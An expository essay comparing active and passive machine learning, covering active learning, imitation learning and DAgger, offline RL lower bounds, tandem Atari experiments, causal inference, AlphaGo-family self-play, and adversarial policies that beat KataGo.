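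Gains on ordinary classification tasks are usually smaller. In Settles's example, a program learned to tell messages about baseball from those about hockey. After 30 labels, it was 81% accurate if it had selected the messages it classified with the least confidence, and 73% if the messages had been selected at random.

A learner that chooses its own data sometimes does worse than one given random examples. Settles cites a 2007 study in which active learning needed more labels than random selection for some tasks, even with a simple statistical model. In another study, from 2008, standard methods often did much worse than random selection when they had to pick many examples at once. The most uncertain examples tend to resemble each other, so a batch of them may repeat the same information. Those studies predate modern deep learning, but large neural networks face the same difficulty because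 retraining one after each label would take far too much computation, so they also have to pick examples in batches.

Active learning can also fail when people have to label the examples. In an early handwriting experiment, a network generated images for people to identify, but many were meaningless hybrids of different characters that nobody could label. Another problem is that the dataset is suited to the model that chose it, and the examples most useful to that model may be much less useful to its replacement.

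Even so, most published results favour active learning, though Settles warns that researchers may be less likely to publish failures. In a survey he cites, 91% of researchers who had used active learning in large labelling projects said it had fully or partly met their expectations. A fifth of respondents had decided against using it because they doubted it would work for them.

Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) applies the idea to language models that spot problem advertisements, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a huge collection of ads from a written description of what to look for. The system then sends the cases that are hardest to classify to human experts, and the model trains on the experts' labels. After several rounds, fewer than 500 examples had replaced a training set of 100,000, and the model's agreement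 with experts had risen by up to 65%. Larger models in commercial use needed up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality.

Choosing the examples can't fully explain this result. The 100,000 original labels came from crowd workers and the new ones from experts, so label quality changed along with the method of selection. A model trained on crowd workers' labels will partly learn their mistakes, and more labels of the same kind won't correct them. Training another model on 500 random ads with expert labels would show how much the selection contributed.

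### Searching a collection or having all of it

In a 2016 essay, Gwern claims that an image classifier will do better if it can search Google Images for the most informative pictures. One reader objected at the time that searching couldn't be more powerful than getting the whole collection in advance.

The objection is correct about information. Suppose the engineers have already tested 1,000 bolts at random loads and recorded every result. A binary search through the records checks about ten of them and ends at two neighbouring loads, one at which the bolt held and one at which it broke. A passive learner that reads all 1,000 records finds the same two loads. A learner with the full labelled collection can work out anything an active learner can work out from its selection, since it can ignore the rest. This argument reverses Gwern's superset proof so that it favours the passive learner.

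It also has the same weakness as the original proof, because it assumes the learner makes the best possible use of the data. Real training methods don't automatically ignore unhelpful examples, so a surplus of dog photos can hurt a classifier even when the collection includes enough cats. Training on everything can also take too much computing power. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents a method that reduces this by picking a smaller training set whose examples are both useful and different from each other.

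The objection also depends on the collection already being labeled. Google had plenty of ads, but it didn't have an expert's opinion on each one. When labels are expensive, a learner that chooses which examples to have labeled can gain information that a passive learner with the same budget would miss, even if both have the whole collection. If the collection doesn't contain the kind of example the learner needs, searching it or reading all of it won't help, and someone or something has to produce new data.

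## When can a fixed dataset not replace acting?

When a system steers a car or plays a game, each action affects the situation it faces next. A system that learned from a record of someone else's actions can therefore get into situations that the record doesn't contain. In active learning, by contrast, a bolt breaks at the same load whatever the learner predicted, and the system's predictions don't change what it will face next.

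### Copying an expert

The simplest way to learn to act from a fixed dataset is imitation learning. In its basic form, known as behaviour cloning, engineers record what an expert did in each situation, then use ordinary supervised learning to train a system to predict the expert's action from the situation.

Suppose the expert is a careful driver. She stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the view from there. The trained system steers almost as well as she does, but sooner or later it makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge. The recordings contain few examples of what to do there, so the system is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

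Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose that in the situations the expert encounters, the system picks a different action from hers with probability ε. Suppose also that a bad step costs at most 1. Over a task of T steps, the expected extra cost can then be as high as

T²ε.

The first factor of T comes from the system having T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most Tε. The second comes from what can happen next: the system may be somewhere unfamiliar and get every remaining step wrong, and almost T steps can remain. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the system has about a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path, and the bound is 10 mistakes. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.1.

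Some problems come close to this worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. A simple version would be a system that has to write alternating 0s and 1s by looking at the last digit it wrote. After one slip, every later digit is wrong until a second slip cancels the first. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes.

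Ross and colleagues proposed a solution called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The system first learns from recordings of the expert. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The system adds these examples to its data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process. Its data soon include the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

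If a system has error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10. (The guarantee for DAgger itself also includes a constant that doesn't grow with T.) A driver can usually steer back to the middle of the lane, so u is small. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying.

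The two bounds also use different error rates. A system trained with DAgger must handle a wider range of situations, so it may make mistakes more often. With u = 1 and T = 100, though, its error rate would have to be 100 times higher to cancel the advantage.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer by copying a person's driving. Training on more of the person's laps didn't improve it, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The system that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, and training on more of the expert's play didn't help. DAgger eventually taught the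 system to get unstuck.

In a third test, the system read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain was small, probably because the previous guess is only a small part of the system's input; the image of the next letter is the same whatever the system guessed.

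Gwern uses the quadratic bound to explain a weakness of Go programs trained only on human games. In Go, a ladder is a zigzag chase across the board in which one player keeps extending a threatened group of stones and the other keeps threatening it. Good players can predict how a ladder will end, so they avoid playing out a losing one. A program that has learned only from their games may respond badly when an opponent starts one. Gwern mentions the same problem with "mirroring", in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. A program that explores for itself will encounter such positions in training.

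### How far better copying can go

The quadratic bound became a standard reason to let imitators interact with their experts. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the gap between imitators with and without this interaction is often much smaller than the bound suggests. The bound takes the error rate per step as given, whereas they asked how many demonstrations a system needs and found that the number depends on how training penalises its mistakes.

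The older analysis counts the actions that the system gets wrong. Foster and colleagues analysed the log loss, which adds up

log(1/π(a | x))

over every action a that the expert took in a situation x, where π(a | x) is the probability the system gives to that action. It is a common choice in practice, and language models use it in pretraining.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The system has n demonstrations and chooses from a set Π of possible policies. With high probability, it then falls short of the expert by at most about

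T · log|Π| / n,

where the older analysis gives T² · log|Π| / n. For T = 100 and log|Π| = 10, getting the shortfall down to 1 takes about 1,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

The proof is about whole runs of the task. The system and the expert go through the same situations as long as they make the same choices, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever is in control, and the expert's runs are enough to estimate it. If they disagree, the system loses at most T. The log loss makes the chance of any disagreement fall in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. In the earlier example this chance was Tε, which grows with the length of the task and so added the second factor of T.

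Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the order of T/n for all problems of this kind, even if it can query the expert along its own path. But their result depends on three conditions:

- **The system can represent the expert's policy.** It needs the same relevant information as the expert and a flexible enough network.
- **It uses the same parameters at every step.** If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T. The quadratic dependence then returns, and DAgger can do better. Nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps.
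- **The expert doesn't act at random.** If she does, the number of demonstrations can again grow with T², but this is just as true for learners that query her.

The two video games don't meet the first condition. The expert in Super Mario Bros. could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The system that copied it used simple linear classifiers on a coarse picture of Mario's surroundings. This system could never match the expert, so it needed to learn what to do after its own mistakes.

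Foster and colleagues met the condition in their experiments by giving the copies the same kind of network as the expert. The copies then did no worse on longer tasks when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game Beamrider. They did worse on longer sequences when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the right order, because the expert needed a more complicated network for longer sequences.

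Even under these conditions, interaction can sometimes help a great deal. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but her second move easily corrects a bad first one. A learner that interacts can learn the correction without learning to copy the first move. In another example, the expert never visits a situation that would reveal at once which of two policies she is following. A learner that visits it on purpose needs only a few runs. A learner confined to the expert's recordings never sees it, and neither does DAgger, because it doesn't explore deliberately. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived, but the second clearly shows a learner benefiting from choosing which situations to visit.

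### When no fixed dataset is large enough

A model trained to copy an expert can't be expected to do much better than the expert, but a model trained with offline RL can, at least in principle, because its dataset includes rewards.

In small problems, whether a fixed dataset can replace acting depends mainly on how well it covers the combinations of situation and action. With 50 situations and four actions, there are 200 combinations. If the dataset has enough examples of each, a learner can work out the best policy from it, and a learner that chooses its own actions has little advantage. Real problems usually have far too many combinations for this, so the learner has to generalise from the ones it has seen.

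Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that generalising from a fixed dataset can be extremely hard even under generous assumptions. The result depends on two quantities. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. With γ = 0.99, the learner in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead. The other quantity, d, is the number of features that describe each combination of situation and action. The long-run value of a combination is a weighted sum of these features,

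Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The learner knows the features φ and has to find the weights θ. With only d unknown weights, one might expect about d well-chosen measurements to be enough. Zanette showed that for some problems, any fixed dataset has to include roughly

(1/(1 − γ))ᵈ

different combinations. This is true even if a helper who knows the whole family of possible problems picks the dataset, as long as the helper has to pick it before seeing any results. For every combination in the dataset, the learner even receives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next. More measurements of the same combinations would therefore add nothing.

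In one of these families, each problem has a hidden direction w, a list of d numbers that are zero or more and whose squares add up to 1. The learner can take a safe action worth ½, which ends the task, or it can choose a point a, which is also a list of d numbers. If it chooses a point, it gets another turn with probability

(a₁w₁ + … + a_dw_d)/γ,

or with certainty if this is more than 1. The closer the point is to w, the better its chance of continuing. For each w there are two versions of the problem. In one, points very close to w pay a small reward, and choosing w again and again earns a total of 1, or twice as much as the safe action. In the other, no point pays anything, so the safe action is best.

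A fixed dataset can distinguish the two versions only if it includes a point very close to w. Since w could be any direction, the dataset needs a point close to every direction, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with d.

A learner that can react to its results needs only d + 1 trials. It first tries d points, each with γ in one position and zeros elsewhere. For the i-th point, the probability of getting another turn is wᵢ, so these d trials determine w. The learner then tries w and checks whether it gets a reward. In practice, it would have to repeat each trial to estimate the probabilities.

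The formula (1/(1 − γ))ᵈ is only a rough guide to the size of the gap. Zanette's explicit bound has about half that exponent. For γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the bound is still about 1.3 million combinations, compared with 11 trials for the adaptive learner. For d = 20, it is about 3 trillion combinations, compared with 21 trials.

The adaptive learner does better because its early results show it where to look next, as in the binary search for a bolt's breaking load. In the search for a narrow band of dangerous vibrations, early results gave no such clues, so choosing the order of the tests didn't help.

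This is a worst-case result, and it applies to tasks with no fixed end. If the task has T steps, the value is linear in the same way, and the feedback is exact, then about dT well-chosen measurements are enough, so the exponential gap disappears. Zanette also lists several kinds of problem with more regular structure that learners can solve from fixed data. Using neural networks doesn't avoid the worst case, because they include linear functions. But the proof doesn't establish how often key information is hidden this way in practical problems.

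### Two learners with the same experience

Active and passive learners are hard to compare because they usually have different data. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein avoided this problem in an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They reared the kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and its movements carried the other around, so both saw much the same things. The active kittens later put out their paws to meet a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at approaching objects. The passive kittens failed these tests.

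Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with Atari games. They trained two agents with the same design in tandem. The active agent played the game, while the passive agent played only when the researchers tested it. Both trained on the active agent's experience, with the same examples in the same order. Their training differed only in the random settings their networks started from.

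Each agent had a network that estimated the total future reward from each available action. When playing, the agent nearly always took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally took a random one. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn to play well from data that was enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair gave their highest estimates to different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

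Suppose the active agent overestimates the value of moving left at a certain point. It moves left, loses a life and lowers its estimate. The passive agent started from different settings, so it might instead overestimate the value of standing still. The active agent rarely stands still there, so the shared data contain little to correct this mistake. When the researchers test the passive agent, it stands still and loses.

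Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes.

One possible cause was bootstrapping, in which the agent trains partly on its own estimates. Its target for an action is the immediate reward plus γ times its estimate for the best next action, so one inflated estimate can inflate others. To test this, they gave the passive agent the targets calculated by its active partner. The inflated estimates disappeared, but the performance gap narrowed only a little. They concluded that bootstrapping widens the gap but doesn't cause it.

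Another possible cause was that the data included too few examples of actions the active agent considered bad. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did substantially better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself, which doesn't add new actions to the record, made no real difference. The agents normally trained on the most recent million steps. Letting the passive agent use a longer history helped somewhat, but mostly delayed when it fell behind. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had earlier got strong results from offline training, but with a record of 200 million steps.

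The third factor was the network's tendency to generalise wrongly about actions it had rarely seen. The gap between the passive agent and its partner was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the passive agent used its partner's network for everything except the final layer, it played just as well as its partner. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the gap is mainly caused by poor coverage combined with this kind of generalisation.

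In one of their tests, they copied an agent that had already learned to play, froze the original, and kept training the copy on the original's games. The two started with identical networks, so at first the copy was training on exactly the games it would have played itself. Even so, it soon got much worse at all but the easiest games. This happened even when they used plain supervised learning to train the copy to predict the scores that the original went on to get. The copy's predictions were accurate for the actions that the original usually took, but they were wrong for some unusual actions, and these errors were enough to make it play badly.

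A passive tool AI may therefore answer questions about familiar choices very well and still give bad advice. To find the best action, it has to compare all the possible actions, including those that hardly appear in its data.

In another test, the passive agent also played and trained on some of its own games. When these made up 10–20% of its training data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Since the passive agent had already seen everything its partner saw, it needed data about its own mistakes rather than better data in general.

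However, the agents in these tests used a method designed for online learning. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the actions in the record or lower the estimates for actions with little data. Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to training without strong safeguards like these. The experiments therefore show that acting corrects a particular kind of error, but they don't show that a fixed record could never teach an agent to play well.

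### How much interaction is enough?

A system might avoid this problem by first learning to predict what each action leads to. It should then matter less who took the actions in its data, since the laws of motion are the same for everyone. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. It used DreamerV3, which learns a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) and then trains its policy entirely on experience generated by that model.

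One study compared an active agent with two kinds of offline agent. One kind saw the active agent's data in the original order, as in the tandem experiments, and the other had all of that data from the start. Both generally did worse than the active agent, though the kind that had all the data from the start sometimes learned faster at first and did just as well on some tasks.

In one task, a point had to travel through a maze from one corner to the opposite one, and only the active agent learned to do it. The record contained 650 visits to the typical place on the active agent's final route, compared with about 55 and 37 for the offline agents' routes. The offline agents had wandered into parts of the maze where their world models were unreliable.

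This happens because training rewards a policy for actions that the world model predicts will succeed, including some that only appear to work because the model is wrong. When an active agent tries such an action, it discovers the error, and the new data help correct the model. An offline agent can keep training on the same error. Giving the offline agents the active agent's world model reduced the gap on some tasks but didn't remove it.

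Chen and colleagues trained offline agents on only the second half of the active agent's record, which was recorded after it had become skilled. These agents did worse than those trained on the full record, so the active agent's early, clumsy attempts had been useful.

Data from an agent that explored for its own sake worked much better. This agent was rewarded for reaching situations where several versions of its model disagreed. Offline agents trained on its data generally did at least as well as the policy the exploring agent itself learned for the task, and on some tasks they matched an agent trained online for that task alone. On harder tasks, too much of the purely exploratory data was irrelevant, and mixing exploration with ordinary reward worked better. So a fixed dataset can substitute well for acting if whoever collected it explored widely enough.

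The offline agent generally did about as well as the active agent when 10% of its data came from its own attempts. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when its world model was making unusually large errors on its current behaviour. It achieved similar results with an average of 5.7% of the data coming from its own attempts, ranging from 0.5% on a version of Space Invaders to 9.8% on a task that involved picking up and placing an object. These percentages count only training data. The adaptive method also ran the agent for four episodes after every 5,000 steps to check how large the errors were, so its total interaction was greater.

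These results support a weaker version of the learning argument. For tasks like these, a system may need to see the results of its own choices, but most of its data can come from elsewhere.

### Cause and effect

There is another reason why a record may be insufficient, and it applies even to a learner that only wants to make predictions. Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. Perhaps A is random and B copies it with 90% reliability. Or perhaps B is random and A copies it. In both cases, an observer will find

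both on: 45%, both off: 45%, only A on: 5%, only B on: 5%.

A million more observations would give the same percentages, so they can't show which switch controls the other. But if someone turns A on by hand, B will be on 90% of the time when A controls B and 50% of the time when B controls A. A hidden third switch that controls both could also produce the same pattern, and then turning A on would have no effect on B.

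The same problem arises whenever a system has to predict the effect of doing something new. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may show that those who took it died more often, even if it helped them. A tool that predicts deaths from such records may be very accurate and still give bad advice about who should take the drug.

A passive learner can learn about cause and effect from a fixed dataset of interventions that someone else made, such as a record of randomised trials. In some special cases, it can work out the causes from observations alone.

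Passive learners can also learn how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to learning to be a scientist by reading about past experiments in a textbook, then doing new ones. They created a world with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its findings to choose the best action. A network learned only by copying the expert's actions.

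In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was part of the strongest influence on E, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far or relying on correlations. When it could only observe during the test, it could no longer do this.

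A second experiment had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a signal showed which five. The network learned to test just those, even for combinations it had never seen in training. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model, trained only to predict text, could use similar strategies after reading a few examples with explanations.

But the networks had very favourable training data. The expert's behaviour was close to perfect, and there were so many demonstrations that no network saw the same episode twice. Training a system this way in chemistry or medicine would first require a huge record of well-designed experiments.

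Still, a system that had learned passively was good at finding things out when it was later able to intervene. A tool could do much the same if people ran the experiments it proposed, as Karnofsky suggested. One experiment is enough for the two switches, but a system practising a game or a physical skill might need thousands of attempts, and having a person carry out each one would slow it down enormously.

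## What did AlphaGo and its successors show about learning by play?

A computer can play Go against itself as often as its owners can afford, whereas people couldn't carry out millions of practice attempts for it. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every possible sequence of moves.

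Gwern says AlphaGo's training on human moves was "only a prelude" to the self-play that raised it from professional to superhuman level. AlphaGo's design only partly supports this account.

### The parts of AlphaGo

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate human players by predicting their next moves in 30 million positions from an internet Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

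They then copied this network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted it in much the same way as Zoph and Le's controller, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game therefore became more likely, including the bad ones, so it took many games for good moves to become more likely than bad ones. The self-play network beat the human-trained network in more than 80% of games.

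AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. When trained on human games, the network largely memorised the results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so millions of positions may come from far fewer independent games. Silver and colleagues had the self-play network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. In this case, self-play helped by supplying far more separate games than any human collection contained, though a human collection of that size might have worked too.

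The last part is tree search. Before each move, AlphaGo simulates thousands of continuations. At every position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of that move in the simulations so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and P is the probability that a policy network gives it. The bonus u shrinks as N grows, so the search also explores promising moves it has rarely tried, much as UCB does with the arms of a bandit. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast, crude playout to the end of the game. After the simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

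The self-play policy network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo performed better when the human-trained one supplied P. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The same conflict came up with bandits, where the best strategies for earning reward were not the best for finding things out. However, AlphaGo did better with a value network trained on the self-play network's games than with one trained on the human-trained network's games.

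The full AlphaGo program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In that match, the network trained by imitation still chose which moves to consider, and the self-play network contributed only through the value network it had helped to train.

Gwern's figures for the gain from self-play also need correcting. Without search, the self-play network won 85% of games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan amateur. A player one amateur rank above their opponent wins about 79% of games, so this network was roughly 3 dan and the network trained on human games perhaps a rank lower. Both are well short of professional level, which AlphaGo reached by combining imitation, self-play and search.

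### With and without human games

A year after Gwern's essay, DeepMind trained a Go program without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this program, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to none.

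That score doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same fixed record of AlphaGo Zero's games. One design change added over 600 Elo points, and another added about 600 more. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.) For comparison, the final AlphaGo Zero, which had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days, was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee.

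DeepMind also made a fairer comparison. It trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from the internet server, then tested both networks on professional games and had them play each other using search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
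| Playing strength | Better at first | Much better overall; ahead within 24 hours of training |

(The main text of the paper has the human-trained network ahead on predicting winners, which contradicts the figures in its own table.)

This is close to a direct test of the claim that agents learn better than tools, and the result depends on the task. A tool meant to predict a professional's moves should learn from human games. For finding the best move, the self-play network is better, even if it only recommends moves and never plays them. If the figures in the table are right, it was also better at judging who was winning, although it had never seen a human game.

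Starting from human games didn't help in the long run either. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, but then lost 89 games to 11 against the final AlphaGo Zero. The hand-designed inputs make it hard to tell how much the human games mattered.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. In a hundred-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have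 been much better at picking which ones to examine. However, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later version of Stockfish, Stockfish 17, which combines conventional search with a small neural network, as the strongest chess engine.

DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict how a game responds to each move, so its search didn't need the rules. It matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play Atari games.

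AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, relied much more on people. StarCraft II is the hardest of these games. Players manage whole armies in real time and see only part of the map, and a program making random moves would almost never find a workable strategy. AlphaStar therefore began by copying about 971,000 recorded human games, which put it above roughly 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing against a league of other agents, some of which trained specifically to find its weaknesses, though its training still penalised it for straying far from human play. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

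### How self-play makes a player stronger

AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing against itself, even though its opponent had the same knowledge, because search provided extra knowledge.

The program has a single network that, for any position s, produces a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v, from −1 to +1, of who will win. Suppose that in some position the network gives 60% to capturing three stones and 5% to a quiet defensive move. The search simulates mostly the capture at first, but in those simulations the opponent then takes a much larger group. The capture's average result falls, so the search starts simulating the defence more often. If 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations try the defence, the search gives that move a probability π of 75%, whereas the network alone would probably have played the capture.

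AlphaGo Zero plays the whole game this way, and the rules then determine the winner, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term moves the estimate v towards the actual result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, so the network learns to suggest the defence immediately. The next search can start from that suggestion and spend its simulations on what happens afterwards. Since the search improves with the network, it again finds better moves than the network does, and the process repeats.

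The second term is the log loss from imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by copying, but it copies its own search instead of human players. Even at the end of training, the network had more to copy, since its rating was 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search.

Self-play could narrow to a few moves. To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a quarter of the weight on the noise, so that every move has some chance of being tried. It also learns from how the search divided its simulations among moves, not only from the move it played, which preserves some of the variety that the first AlphaGo got from human games.

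A learner gets more information from the result of a game against an equal opponent. If both sides are equally likely to win, the result gives one bit of information about who is stronger. If one side wins 99% of the time, the result gives only 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't tell which moves were better than others. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so games stay close.

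Self-play also corrects the kind of overestimate that made the passive agents fail in the Atari experiments, but only if the opponent can exploit the mistake.

### A strong chess player from a fixed dataset

The comparison in Go was between self-play and records of human moves, but people can make much richer datasets. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human chess games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. They used supervised learning to train a Transformer to predict the scores. In play, it picks the move with the highest predicted score, without looking ahead.

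The largest version had a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It had a little help from Stockfish, which chose the move once the program's top five moves all looked like certain wins, because the program otherwise sometimes switched between winning plans and never finished the game. Memorization can't explain its success, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that aren't in the dataset.

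The model did worse against other programs than against people. Its Lichess rating against programs was 2299, compared with 2713 for the Stockfish settings that produced its training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may be better at punishing an occasional blunder.

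They also ran a tournament that included networks trained by self-play, both with and without search. Without search, the passively trained Transformer was rated 2299, above AlphaZero's value network at 1992 but below the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, at 2418. The Transformer was about ten times the size of AlphaZero's network, but a version a third the size of AlphaZero's was still rated 2025. With search, AlphaZero rose to 2470 and Leela to 2858.

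Differences in design make even this ranking uncertain. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched earlier grandmaster-level Transformers with a thirtieth of the computation, mainly by better representing positions on the board.

The chess dataset avoids the main weakness of expert records because it includes the consequences of bad moves as well as good ones. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a smaller network only on Stockfish's best moves, it solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles. When they trained it on scores for all legal moves, it solved 83.3%. Most of the gain seems to come from having about thirty labels per position instead of one.

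These results weaken the claim that a fixed dataset can't supply what an agent learns. But Stockfish produced the scores by trying out moves on an internal board, so the dataset records an enormous number of simulated actions. Ruoss and colleagues add that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher. Self-play doesn't have this limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which contradicted centuries of accepted wisdom. A supervised learner could copy such a move once it was in the record, but would have had little reason to recommend it before then.

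### Losing to bad players

Gwern argues that a model trained on expert records may have "huge gaping holes" in its understanding, and that RL training would quickly expose them. Go has since provided a good test of this. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues held KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

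The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

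The second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour for each move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start.

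In theory, ideal self-play in a two-player game converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play runs for a limited time and covers only positions that arise in its own games. Two copies of a strong player presumably build vulnerable rings of stones very rarely, and if they do, both may misjudge them.

In self-play, a mistake can survive because both players share it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found examples in two simpler games, Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can determine the correct result of every position. In some self-play games, a player won from a losing position because the opponent missed the winning reply, and the network then learned from the wrong result. The findings cover only those two games, but the cause is present in all self-play, because the opponent always has the same weaknesses.

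KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another adversary won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024. That network had received more than twice as much of this corrective training and used 65,536 simulations per move.

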